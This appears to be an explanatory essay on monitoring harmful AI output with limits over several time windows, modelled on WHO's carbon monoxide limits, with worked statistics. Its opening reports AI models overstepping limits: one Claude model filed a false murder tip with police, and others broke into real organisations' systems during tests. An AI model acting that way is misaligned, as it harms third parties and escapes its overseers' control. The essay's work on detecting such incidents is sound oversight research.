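On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). One of the pages belonged to a police site, where Claude filled in a form saying that it might have information, WPXI's *Anthropic’s Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic told the police 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

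The tip probably did little damage because the site had marked it as spam, but the police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A single tip would not have exceeded an hourly limit on the number of harmful outputs. It would have exceeded a ceiling of zero, but Anthropic could not have acted until someone found it.

Anthropic was similarly slow to detect more serious incidents. Axios reports in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) that three Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity exercises, starting in April. The two organisations that Anthropic could reach had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic began reviewing its records on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, and had found all three incidents by the next day.

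The evidence had been in the records for up to three months, and people found it within about a day of looking. If a company reviews its records only every three months, it can fail to notice a burst until three months after it ends, even with a 15-minute limit.

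## How could limits over several time windows be set for AI output?

A company would have to define the harm, choose a detector, measure how many harmful outputs are normal, set a limit for each time window, and decide in advance who acts when a count exceeds its limit. This section uses the invented example of a text-writing service that sometimes produces scam messages meant to trick people into giving up their bank passwords.

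Limits over several time windows suit scams because the harm adds up. Outputs that could each cause a disaster, such as working instructions for a biological weapon, should have a ceiling of zero, and a person should review every detection.

### What counts as one harmful output?

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) recommend starting with a question that names who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the harm, the event to count, and the time period. For the invented service, the question could be how many of the answers it sends to users each hour are ready-to-use scam messages.

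The company also has to decide what counts as one event. If a user asks for five versions of the same scam, that could be one event or five. Mengesha and colleagues faced this problem when they searched a public database for cases of chatbots encouraging self-harm. They counted the two matching entries for 2024 as two harms, but the 12 entries for 2025 as between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, apparently because a few entries described large groups of people. Recording the account behind each output would let the company count both outputs and accounts.

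A detector usually gives each output a score, and the company chooses the score at which the detector flags an output. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) set that threshold using human-labelled examples, so that false alarms stay below a chosen rate. The quality of the detector mattered more than the method of setting the threshold. A detector trained for the task caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, while Llama Guard, a general-purpose safety classifier, caught fewer than 80% of the unsafe conversations in another.

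The detector also has to be fast enough for the window. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that companies combine real-time filters with slower classifiers and periodic reviews of their records. An overnight review can't support a 15-minute limit. Each output it flags should be counted at the time the system produced it, or every overnight review will look like a burst of harmful output.

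### A count or a share?

A limit only on the share of harmful requests answered, like xAI's 1 in 20, lets harm grow with traffic. If the invented service answers 5% of 400 scam requests an hour, it produces 20 scam messages an hour. If requests rise to 4,000 an hour, the company has to cut the share to 0.5% to stay at 20.

Engineers have dealt with the same problem in chemical plants. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, sets different limits depending on how often a system has to act. It limits the probability of failure per demand for systems that have to act once a year or less, and dangerous failures per hour for those that have to act more often. Intertek (2026) explains that a rarely used system may sit idle for years before it is needed.

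Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, connect the two measures for the process industry:

hazard rate = demand rate × probability of failure on demand

Their example is a safety valve that has to open when gas pressure gets too high. If that happens twice a year, the valve is allowed to fail one time in 200. If it happens 20 times a year, the valve is allowed to fail only one time in 2,000, because the tolerable number of accidents is the same. A limit on failures per hour stays the same however often the valve has to open.

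A limit on the risk from each rocket launch has the same weakness as a limit on the share. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) lists safety limits from many industries and gives the US limit on the public's risk from a space launch as about 1 in 10,000. A company that launches 100 rockets a year can meet this limit every time and still expose the public to a risk of about 1 in 100 over the year.

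Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, applies the distinction to language models and warns that the two measures are not interchangeable. A user who wants to know whether the next answer will be right needs a probability per task, while someone responsible for all the scam messages leaving a service needs to know how many leave per hour.

The company should still record the share, because it helps explain a rise in the count. If requests have doubled and the share hasn't changed, there are more scammers. If the share has doubled, someone has probably found a way round the refusals. Mengesha and colleagues classify trends by a similar pair of measures, exposure and harm per exposure, and call a trend "Mitigating" when the first rises and the second falls. But if exposure triples while harm per exposure falls by a third, the total harm doubles,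 so the label can mislead without a limit on the count.

### Setting the four limits

Assume that harmful outputs are detected at a steady rate and independently of each other, and that the company has counted an average of 20 an hour over four weeks. That is long enough to make the average accurate to within about 2%, but one day would be too short. If the company measured on a day that happened to be 5% low, its 24-hour limit would cause about 18 false alarms a year instead of one.

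The company can next choose time windows that match how quickly it can respond, since a 15-minute window is useful only if someone can act at any hour. Nobody has measured a half-life for the harm from a scam message, so the company can't match the windows to how quickly that harm clears. The example uses WHO's four windows for comparison.

When events are independent and their average rate is steady, the number in a window follows the Poisson distribution:

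P(n) = e^(−m) × mⁿ ÷ n!

Here m is the average number per window and P(n) is the chance of getting exactly n. For 15 minutes, m is 5. Adding up P(n) for n = 17 and above gives about 1 in 50,000. There are 35,040 such windows in a year, so an alarm at 17 would sound by chance about 0.7 times a year. An alarm at 16 would sound 2.4 times a year. The company wants no more than one false alarm a year from each window, so it sets the alarm at 17.

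The same calculation gives the other three alarms. Each counter starts at zero when its window begins, and the alarm sounds when the count reaches the number in the third column. The last two columns show the average time to catch a tenfold burst (to 200 an hour) and a lasting 20% rise (to 24 an hour) if each begins at the start of a window.

| Window | Normal count | Alarm at | Multiple of normal | False alarms a year | Tenfold burst | 20% rise |
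|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 5 | 17 | 3.4 | 0.7 | 5 minutes | 60 days |
| 1 hour | 20 | 39 | 1.95 | 0.95 | 12 minutes | 14 days |
| 8 hours | 160 | 202 | 1.26 | 0.85 | 1 hour | 33 hours |
| 24 hours | 480 | 543 | 1.13 | 0.93 | 2.7 hours | 1 day |

The 15-minute limit catches the burst after 17 scam messages, and the 24-hour limit catches it after 543. The 24-hour limit catches the small rise sooner, with a 92% chance of triggering on the first day. The 15-minute limit would take two months, because an average of six messages in 15 minutes is hard to distinguish from an average of five.

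A brief burst may exceed the limits for only the shorter windows. Ten minutes at 200 scam messages an hour produces about 33, enough to set off the 15-minute and 1-hour alarms. The 8-hour count would reach about 190 and the 24-hour count about 510, both within their limits.

A burst that falls across the boundary between two fixed windows may not set off an alarm in either. A running count of the last 15 minutes solves this, but it creates many more opportunities for false alarms. By a standard approximation, an alarm threshold of 17 would then produce about six false alarms a year, and the 24-hour threshold about seven. Raising the thresholds to 19 and 560 brings each back to one a year or less.

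Allowing fewer false alarms raises the alarm threshold only slightly in the short windows. If the company accepted one false alarm a month instead of one a year, the 15-minute threshold would fall from 17 to 15.

### The same shape as WHO's limits, for a different reason

Like WHO's limits, these allow higher averages over shorter windows. WHO allows them because the blood takes time to absorb carbon monoxide, while the example allows them because small counts vary more relative to their average. The typical random variation in a Poisson count is the square root of its average, which is about 45% of an average of 5 and under 5% of an average of 480.

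The shape therefore depends on how busy the service is, whereas WHO's limits for a room don't change with the number of people in it. With 100 times as many harmful outputs, the 15-minute alarm would be at about 1.19 times the normal count and the 24-hour alarm at about 1.01 times, so the four limits would be almost the same multiple of the normal count.

The calculation also doesn't show that 542 scam messages a day is acceptable. If the service had started with ten times as many, the same method would have produced limits about ten times as high. An alarm at these levels means only that something has probably changed. To limit the harm itself, someone has to decide how many scam messages are too many.

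### Who does what

The action should depend on both the window and how far the count is above normal. A day with 543 scam messages is a reason to look for a cause, but not to withdraw the model. The company could set several levels for each window, as San Diego did for carbon monoxide. In this invented grid, the review levels are the alarms already calculated. The company would set the other levels by deciding how much harm to tolerate, and random variation alone would almost never push a count that high.

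| Window | Review | Throttle | Switch off the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 17 | 40 | 80 |
| 1 hour | 39 | 100 | 150 |
| 8 hours | 202 | 400 | 600 |
| 24 hours | 543 | 900 | 1,500 |

Each action needs a named person and a deadline.

| Action | What it involves | Who is responsible | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review | Read the flagged outputs and look for a common cause | Engineer on call | 15 minutes |
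| Throttle | Cap requests per account, or limit the feature to known customers | Engineer on call, without asking permission | 5 minutes |
| Switch off the feature | Stop the service from writing messages of this type | Duty manager | 15 minutes |
| Withdraw the model | Return to an older model if the harm continues through other features | A named executive | 4 hours |
| Notify a regulator | Report any switch-off or withdrawal, and anything the law requires | Head of legal | 24 hours, or sooner if the law says so |

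In the tenfold burst, the engineer gets a review alert after 5 minutes and a throttle alert after 12. Suppose the cap halves the rate to 100 an hour. The 15-minute count then settles at about 25 and the hourly count at about 100, neither high enough to switch off the feature. But the 8-hour count keeps climbing and reaches 600 after nearly six hours, when the duty manager has to switch the feature off. The longer window matters here because the cap only partly worked.

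A single burst can set off several of these alarms, and people who get too many alerts start to ignore them. Sidhu and colleagues recommend grouping duplicate alerts and sending the most serious first, but never suppressing alerts about severe harm or a new kind of problem. They also want companies to record how many alerts were false and to set a target for how quickly they detect incidents.

Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, lists similar responses to an alarm, including human review and suspending a feature. Most companies lack a fixed link between the alarm and the response. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compared AI with nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation. In those industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, and companies have to prove that they stay within it. In AI, they found loosely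 defined conditions, "possibly followed by a loosely defined risk mitigation action". Setting the throttle and switch-off levels means deciding how much harm to the public is acceptable, so a regulator has a better claim to set them than the company.

### If the detector makes mistakes

The limits so far use detected outputs, which are not the same as harmful ones. When harmful outputs are rare, even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false detections. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives an example in which 0.1% of items break the rules and the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, so about half of its detections are false.

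A company that knows its detector's error rates can correct for them with the Rogan–Gladen formula, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to AI models that judge other models' answers. In a simplified form:

true share = (flagged share − f) ÷ (s − f)

Here s is the share of harmful outputs that the detector catches and f is the share of harmless outputs that it wrongly flags.

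Suppose the service produces 20,000 outputs an hour and the detector flags 20 of them, or 0.1%. If the detector catches 80% of scam messages and wrongly flags 1 in 2,000 harmless outputs, about 0.063% of outputs are scam messages, or 12.5 an hour. Ten of the 20 flags are false, and the detector misses two or three scam messages an hour.

False flags make real changes look smaller. If scam messages increase tenfold, flags rise only from 20 to 110 an hour, so the 15-minute alarm takes nine minutes to go off instead of five. If scam messages increase by 20%, flags rise by only 10%, and the 24-hour alarm takes about four days to catch the change instead of one.

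Missed outputs are a bigger problem because they can make a service look safer than it is, and a reported rate near zero gives almost no information about the true rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined an AI judge that caught only about a fifth of the types of defect in agents handling transactions. If such a judge reports that 10% of cases are defective, the true figure could be around 50%. The paper treats this as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because it tested the judge on types of defect, not individual cases.

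The corrected figure also gets less certain as the detector gets worse. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), its variance is proportional to 1 ÷ (s − f)². If false flags are rare, the margin of error is about four times as large with a detector that catches 20% of scam messages as with one that catches 80%.

No formula helps if a new trick gets past both the model's refusals and the detector, so the company also needs a way for people to report harm directly. Those reports alone should be able to trigger a review. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which 38.3% of incident reports came from people instead of automated monitors.

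### Daily cycles, clusters and growth

Real services are busier at some times than others. Suppose the invented service produces 30 scam messages an hour for 12 hours of the day and 10 an hour for the rest. The average is still 20, and the 24-hour alarm works as before. But the 1-hour alarm would sound falsely about 280 times a year and the 15-minute alarm about 34 times, with the 1-hour false alarms nearly always in the busy half of the day. In the quiet half, a threefold burst would only raise the rate to the normal level for the busy half, so it would probably go unnoticed. The company can fix most of this by calculating a separate baseline for each hour of the day and each day of the week.

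Clusters are harder to deal with. Suppose the 20 messages an hour come from four scammers, each of whom gets five in quick succession. The average hasn't changed, but four scammers in the same 15 minutes would now set off the alarm. This would happen by chance about 665 times a year, or nearly twice a day. The 24-hour alarm would sound falsely about 38 times a year.

Counting accounts instead of messages makes the events closer to independent. With an average of one scammer every 15 minutes, an alarm set at eight accounts would go off falsely less than once a year. It would catch a trick that spreads to many users but miss one account producing hundreds of messages, so the company also needs a limit per account. Even accounts aren't independent if users copy one another, as Vaid's agents did. If a company raises its limits until these clusters no longer set off the alarm, it will miss the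 activity the alarm is meant to catch.

Growth in use causes problems more slowly. If use rises by 5% a month and scam messages rise with it, then after three months the 24-hour alarm will sound on about seven days in ten. The obvious solution is to update the baseline, which Sidhu and colleagues recommend doing at fixed intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after any major change to the model or its filters.

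Updating the baseline can cause a monitor to miss slow changes. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrated this in a simulation of five AI agents that learned by asking each other questions, so their normal behaviour kept changing. A monitor with a fixed baseline raised repeated false alarms, most of which were avoided by a monitor that compared each moment with the previous 200 steps. The researchers then made one agent start giving bad answers up to 75% of the time. The monitor with the moving baseline easily detected this change when it took ten steps but mostly missed it when it took 800, even though the other agents' accuracy gradually fell.

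Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this trade-off. The company can avoid the worst of it by letting only the review levels move with the baseline. The throttle and switch-off levels should stay fixed until a named person agrees in writing to raise them. If the service grows so much that ordinary days reach the throttle level, the company has to improve its filters or admit that it is accepting more harm.

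### Google's budget for errors

Software engineers already use limits over several time windows to decide when to wake someone up. *Alerting on SLOs*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running reliable services, starts from a service level objective (SLO), such as a promise that 99.9% of requests will succeed over 30 days. The remaining 0.1% is the error budget, and the burn rate is how fast the service uses it up. At a burn rate of 1, the budget lasts 30 days, and at 10 it lasts three.

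Google recommends these starting values. A page interrupts the engineer on call immediately, while a ticket can wait until the next working day.

| Long window | Short window | Burn rate | Budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5 minutes | 14.4 | 2% | Page |
| 6 hours | 30 minutes | 6 | 5% | Page |
| 3 days | 6 hours | 1 | 10% | Ticket |

An alert requires the burn rate to be too high over both a long window, such as the past hour, and a short one, such as the past five minutes. The long window shows that the problem is large enough to matter, and the short one shows that it is still happening. With the one-hour window alone, the alert could continue for almost an hour after an engineer had fixed the fault, but adding the five-minute window stops it within about five minutes. The invented scam service could use the same idea to decide when to lift a throttle.

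Google's limits are based on a tolerable total, whereas the Poisson limits are based on the usual number. Suppose the scam service has a budget of 21,600 scam messages a month, one and a half times its usual number. The one-hour page would require 432 scam messages in an hour, so the tenfold burst would never trigger it. The burst would trigger the six-hour page after 5.4 hours, when it reached 1,080 scam messages. A lasting 20% rise would trigger nothing, because it fits within the budget.

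That is too slow to be the only alarm for harm to the public. Google designed its method for failures that mostly inconvenience people, and chose to ignore short bursts that use little of the budget. But the method includes a total that someone has decided is acceptable, which the Poisson limits lack. A company could use the Poisson limits to trigger reviews and a monthly budget to help set the throttle and switch-off levels.

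Google defines its error budget as a share of requests, so the permitted number of errors grows with traffic. An AI company adapting the idea to harmful outputs should instead set a fixed number.

The handbook also warns about services with little traffic. If a service gets only ten requests an hour, one failure uses 13.9% of the monthly budget, which is enough to page an engineer at once. One of Google's remedies is to send artificial requests, and an AI company could similarly test its own service every few minutes with requests it ought to refuse. These tests would catch a filter that had stopped working, but not a trick the company hadn't thought of. If the company mixed the results with real traffic, good test scores could also hide failures that affected users.

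For very strict targets, Google concludes that alerts can't protect the error budget. A service with a 99.999% monthly success target uses up its error budget in 26 seconds of complete failure. Releasing a change to only 1% of users first extends that to 43 minutes. An AI company could release a new image or agent feature the same way, so that someone has time to respond to the first burst of harmful output while few people can add to it.

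### Tests that carry evidence forward

A fixed window discards its count when it ends. If three hours in a row produce 30, 33 and 31 scam messages, none reaches the 1-hour alarm at 39, although together they are very unlikely to be chance. The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, keeps that evidence:

new S = the larger of 0 and (old S + count − reference value)

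To detect a 20% rise, the company could set the reference value at 22, halfway between the normal rate of 20 an hour and the raised rate of 24. Hourly counts of 25, 19, 27 and 26 would give running sums of 3, 0, 5 and 9. At the normal rate, the sum keeps falling back to zero. After a lasting 20% rise, it climbs by about two an hour on average.

An alarm set at a sum of about 39 would go off by chance roughly once a year and would catch the 20% rise after about 19 hours. That is slightly faster than the 24-hour window, and the rise doesn't have to begin at the start of a day. The same alarm would catch the tenfold burst at the end of the first hour, when the sum would jump by 178. One CUSUM can therefore detect much of what several windows would, although the 15-minute alarm is still faster for a burst.

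Researchers have begun to use CUSUM on language models, mostly within a single prompt, answer or conversation. *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes* (2026) uses it to find text that attackers add to a prompt to get around a model's refusals. The method measures how unpredictable each piece of the prompt is and raises an alarm when unpredictability stays unusually high, rather than when it spikes once.

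*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) is about detecting when a model starts making things up. For a given rate of false alarms, there is a theoretical minimum to any detector's average delay. A CUSUM (cumulative sum) detector comes close to that minimum if its statistical assumptions are right. With a poor assumption about the data, the CUSUM in this study took 41 tokens (words or parts of words) to detect the onset, far more than the minimum.

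*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a stronger reason for caution. It tested rules for detecting when a model's performance drifts during a long conversation. The rules were tuned on GPT-4o-mini, then applied unchanged to two other models. A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) rule caught the drift in 6 of 18 conversations with one model and 1 of 18 with the other. A simpler threshold rule caught 11 and 16, but also raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. In ordinary conversations, performance was already declining from the first turn, so the baseline period included part of the decline. A company would make the same mistake if it measured its baseline after a trick had begun to spread.

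Another family of tests works like a series of bets. A monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and bets that the system's behaviour has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the chance of ever reaching 100 units is at most 1%. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) explains that this guarantee holds however often the auditor checks the results and whenever the auditor stops. An ordinary statistical test gives more false alarms the more often someone checks it. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) used such bets to compare an old and a new version of a model on the same prompts, for example to see whether the new one was more toxic.

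More elaborate tests don't always perform better. Schirmer and colleagues compared a single fixed threshold with two betting tests on mathematical answers and harmful conversations. The betting tests sometimes caught more failures, but the fixed threshold caught them earlier. On the mathematical problems, it flagged wrong answers about halfway through.

In the invented service, a CUSUM could replace the 8-hour and 24-hour review levels. It would be harder to write into a law or contract, because a sum of 39 doesn't correspond to a specific number of scam messages in a specific period. It would also be harder for an engineer woken at night to understand than a limit such as "17 in 15 minutes".

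## Where does the comparison with carbon monoxide fail?

The invented scam service is an easy case because one scam message does limited damage, the damage adds up, and a single company can count every output and switch the feature off. Many AI harms lack at least one of these properties, so limits modelled on those for carbon monoxide suit them badly or not at all.

### When one output is enough

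If a service gives working instructions for a biological weapon to someone who can use them, it hardly matters that the service produced nothing else harmful that day.

Some simple arithmetic shows where averages stop being useful. Suppose each harmful output of a certain kind has the same small, independent chance of leading to a disaster, and the public is willing to accept some small chance of that disaster per year. Then:

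permitted outputs per year ≈ accepted chance per year ÷ chance per output

If the accepted chance of disaster is 1 in 1,000 a year and each output has a 1 in 10 million chance of leading to one, the service may produce 10,000 outputs a year, which the company could divide into hourly and daily limits. If each output has a 1 in 200 chance, the permitted number is 0.2, so a single output breaks the limit and only a ceiling of zero makes sense. As under Haber's rule, only the total matters, so the formula doesn't include the timing of the outputs.

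WHO has a better model for such cases than its air guidelines. Under WHO's International Health Regulations, a country must report a single case of smallpox, polio from a wild virus, SARS or a new subtype of human influenza. A WHO briefing says that this applies "irrespective of the context in which it occurs". For cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and some other diseases, the country instead works through four questions:

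- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A country must notify WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions. Local health services must also be able to detect illness or death "above expected levels for the particular time and place", which is similar to how the scam service's review alarms work. The Regulations therefore combine a ceiling for a few diseases with a baseline for everything else, and an AI company could do the same. Gomez and colleagues modelled their criterion for immediate escalation on the list of diseases that countries must always report.

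An "always notify" rule needs people to check each case first. Without that check, a detector like the scam service's, with ten false flags an hour, would send a regulator 240 useless notifications a day. The Regulations allow time for checking. The 24-hour deadline starts when a country has assessed the event, and countries must be able to assess urgent reports within 48 hours.

A zero limit can also become stricter without anyone deciding to tighten it. In *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?*, Miranda Bogen, who writes about AI policy, gives the example of the Delaney Clause, a 1958 US law that banned any food additive shown to cause cancer in people or animals, whatever the dose. Laboratories later learned to detect substances at parts per billion, and the Food and Drug Administration used the clause to ban artificial sweeteners on evidence from rats. Critics called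 the rats' doses unrealistic, while public health advocates said the new methods were revealing harms that had always existed. An AI company could avoid part of this dispute by applying its zero limit only to outputs that would really help someone make a weapon, rather than to every answer that mentions a pathogen.

### A capability exists before any output

The rate of harmful output is zero until someone asks a model for help with a weapon and gets it, so a company that relied on the rate alone would learn of the danger from the first dangerous answer. Limits on output therefore can't replace capability thresholds.

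But capability tests miss things too. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, notes that red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, depends on the testers' skill and imagination. Real users also ask different questions from testers, and may get different behaviour. Kasirzadeh recommends adding continuous monitoring after release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a newer problem, that advanced models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that some risks don't show up in a model's performance at all. A test of what a chatbot can do would do little to predict how many lonely people will come to depend on it.

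Even where the permitted number of harmful outputs is zero, a company can also count events that come before one, such as requests it refuses. If it usually refuses five requests a day for help with pathogens and suddenly refuses 50, someone may be looking for a way round the filter, and the company can investigate before anyone finds one.

Gomez and colleagues give three conditions that together justify acting before any harm has occurred: there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the route to the harm and the harm itself. Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, plausibly meets all three. Yet by their reading, California's SB 53 counts such theft as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage.

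### Harms without a half-life

WHO based its carbon monoxide limits for shorter exposures on measurements of how much exposure causes injury and how quickly the body recovers. Nobody has comparable measurements for most harms from AI.

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) measured a dose-response curve for one kind of chatbot behaviour. They made five versions of an open model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. In one randomised trial, 2,028 UK adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In another, 1,506 people each had a single conversation.

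The warmer versions made people sadder when conversations ended, by about 6 percentage points compared with the colder ones. That sadness grew over the month in every group, and grew faster with the warmer versions. People also found the warmer versions more engaging, but the gap shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve people's psychological or social health.

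Attachment was highest with moderately warm versions of the chatbot and lower with the warmest. A rule that made developers tone down a very warm chatbot could therefore increase attachment, as if carbon monoxide did the most harm at medium concentrations. The trials also measured how attachment varied with the chatbot's manner, rather than how illness varied with the number of harmful outputs. The trials show that researchers can measure such curves, but not what limit to set.

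The right window is just as uncertain. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) collected 185 reports of harm, in which the median length of chatbot use was 12 months. That suggests a window of months instead of hours, though the figure may partly reflect how long chatbots had been popular. Most of the harms began between April and September 2025. OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, which could explain the cluster, but so could growing use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that signs of emotional dependence are associated with heavy use and that long-term studies are lacking.

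Even without a half-life, we can often tell whether a harm clears at all. A company can fix a flaw in its filters within days. A website can delete an image, although copies may survive elsewhere. Nobody can recall instructions that people have already downloaded. Gomez and colleagues ask separately whether someone can contain the harm, regain control, restore the technical systems, and return society to its earlier state. A company that leaks private conversations may close the leak in an hour and restore every system by evening, but it can't make those conversations private again.

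People can often change the half-life of harms that do clear, whereas the body's half-life for carbon monoxide is much harder to shorten. Suppose users post 100 intimate images of real people on a site every day, and the site removes half of those still online every two days. The clearance model used for carbon monoxide gives a steady total of about 290 images online. If removing half takes 20 days, the total is about 2,900. A regulator could therefore limit how long images stay up as well as how many appear. Published instructions do not clear, so their number only grows, and a limit that starts again from zero each day would not count anything released earlier.

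### People adapt to limits

Carbon monoxide doesn't know what the limit is. A scammer might, and could stay just below it or divide the work among many accounts.

Splitting the work among accounts gets around a per-account limit but not a limit on the whole service. In the invented example, the service normally produces 480 scam messages a day, and an alarm sounds at 543. Someone who adds five a day raises the number of alarms from about one a year to about two, and would probably go unnoticed. Someone who adds 24 a day sets off the alarm about once every three weeks. If 20 people each add five a day, the daily average rises to 580, which is above the alarm level.

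A lone scammer who evades the alarm by keeping to five messages a day needs more than five years to get 10,000, instead of one afternoon. The threshold therefore helps against harms that add up, but not against someone who needs only one answer or who can also use ten other companies' services.

The companies can adapt too, perhaps more easily than their users. They could define harmful output narrowly or use a detector that misses more of it. Kasirzadeh warns that companies or others could press for a higher threshold to avoid strict rules. The UK AI Security Institute and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, discussed thresholds with experts at the AI Action Summit. The OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* lists how to make thresholds harder to game as an open question.

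This isn't really a difference from pollution, though, because the companies that emit a gas adapt even though the gas doesn't. Bogen recounts how toxicologists at DuPont realised around 1961 that low doses of PFAS, the "forever chemicals" found in raincoats and food packaging, seemed to enlarge rats' livers. The company later found evidence of links to birth defects and prostate cancer, and suppressed what it knew.

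Gomez and colleagues see a similar conflict in AI. Developers can see most of the early signs of danger but have the least incentive to report them, which is an argument for compulsory reporting. Disease control has a further safeguard, because WHO can act on reports from other sources and ask the country concerned to verify them. The country must give a first reply within 24 hours. If it refuses WHO's help and the risk is large enough, WHO should share what it knows with other countries. An AI regulator could use reports from journalists, researchers and victims in the same way.

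### Models without a meter

Anyone can download an openly released model and run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot count its outputs or apply a limit. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases. When the April 2025 update to GPT-4o turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with over 3 million downloads a month.

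Users can switch off the filters supplied with an open model. People have retrained thousands of open text models to remove their safeguards, and modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse. Some of the worst output therefore comes from systems that no company monitors.

Harm can still be measured further downstream. An outdoor air monitor detects carbon monoxide without identifying the exhaust pipe it came from. Police forces, hospitals and banks could likewise count AI-related cases regardless of which model was involved. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) sorts harms by how often incidents occur relative to exposure. Its categories range from rare cases, through rapid growth, to a persistent high level that people may or may not be reducing. It also warns that a lack of recorded incidents is not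 evidence that none are occurring. Adjusting for exposure is especially difficult for open models, because nobody knows how much people use them.

A downstream count can reveal a burst, but it doesn't provide a way to stop it. Companies that host open models could throttle their own services, which would help somewhat. For copies on private computers, most of the control has to come before release. Casper and colleagues suggest releasing models in stages, so that developers can see how people misuse them while they can still change the plan. They also recommend testing what a model can do after deliberate tampering.

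Developers can also remove dangerous material from the training data. According to experiments reviewed by Casper and colleagues, this can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological weapons, although one attempt with gpt-oss had little effect. Filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science than for general tendencies such as toxic language. If that holds up, developers can do more before release about the harms that need a ceiling than about the everyday harms that would suit window limits. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that society also has to become more resilient to misuse, because prevention is unreliable once a model's weights are public.

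### One stove and one room

A source limit on air pollution caps what one stove, car or factory may emit. An ambient limit, such as WHO's for carbon monoxide, caps the concentration in the air people breathe, whatever the source. Companies' AI thresholds are mostly source limits, and so are the limits in the scam example.

WHO's 2014 guidelines on household fuel show how to get from one to the other. They set a target of 0.16 grams of carbon monoxide a minute for a stove without a chimney, and 0.59 for one with a chimney. WHO chose those rates so that 90% of homes would meet the 24-hour limit, which was then 7 mg/m³. It used a simple model of a kitchen in which the air is evenly mixed:

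concentration = emission rate ÷ (room volume × air changes per hour)

In WHO's data from India, a typical kitchen holds 30 cubic metres of air and replaces it 15 times an hour. A stove at the target emits 9,600 mg an hour, so the concentration is about 21 mg/m³ while the stove burns. If it burns for four hours, the average over the day is 3.6 mg/m³.

If two such stoves both burn in the kitchen for four hours, each meets its target, but the day's average is 7.1 mg/m³, above even the old limit. WHO says that its target still works for several devices if their total burning time is no longer than the model assumes. The target also covers only long-term exposure. If one stove burns for four hours without a break, the eight-hour average is 10.7 mg/m³, slightly above the eight-hour limit.

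Exposure also depends on sources other than the stove. The model predicted that 94% of homes cooking with bottled gas would meet WHO's guideline for fine particles, but measured averages were generally above even a much looser interim target, probably because of kerosene lamps and smoke from neighbours. A chimney improves the air in one home partly by moving smoke outdoors, and some of that smoke enters other homes. An AI company that bans a scammer may similarly move the harm elsewhere if the scammer switches to another service.

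If ten companies each allow 500 scam messages a day, the public could receive 5,000 a day. If ten more companies adopt the same limit, that figure doubles without any company breaking its rule. Kasirzadeh makes the same point about catastrophes: several models that are each below a danger threshold could together exceed it. No company can fix this alone. A regulator or industry body would have to collect comparable counts from all the companies, set a total limit, and lower each company's share as the number of companies grows.

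### Risk that grows a little at a time

Source limits become weaker still if companies judge each model only by its marginal risk, which is the difference between the risk with the model and the risk without it. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for instance, said that the company could adjust its safeguards if a competitor released a comparably dangerous model without similar safeguards. OpenAI would do this only if it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and would keep its own safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

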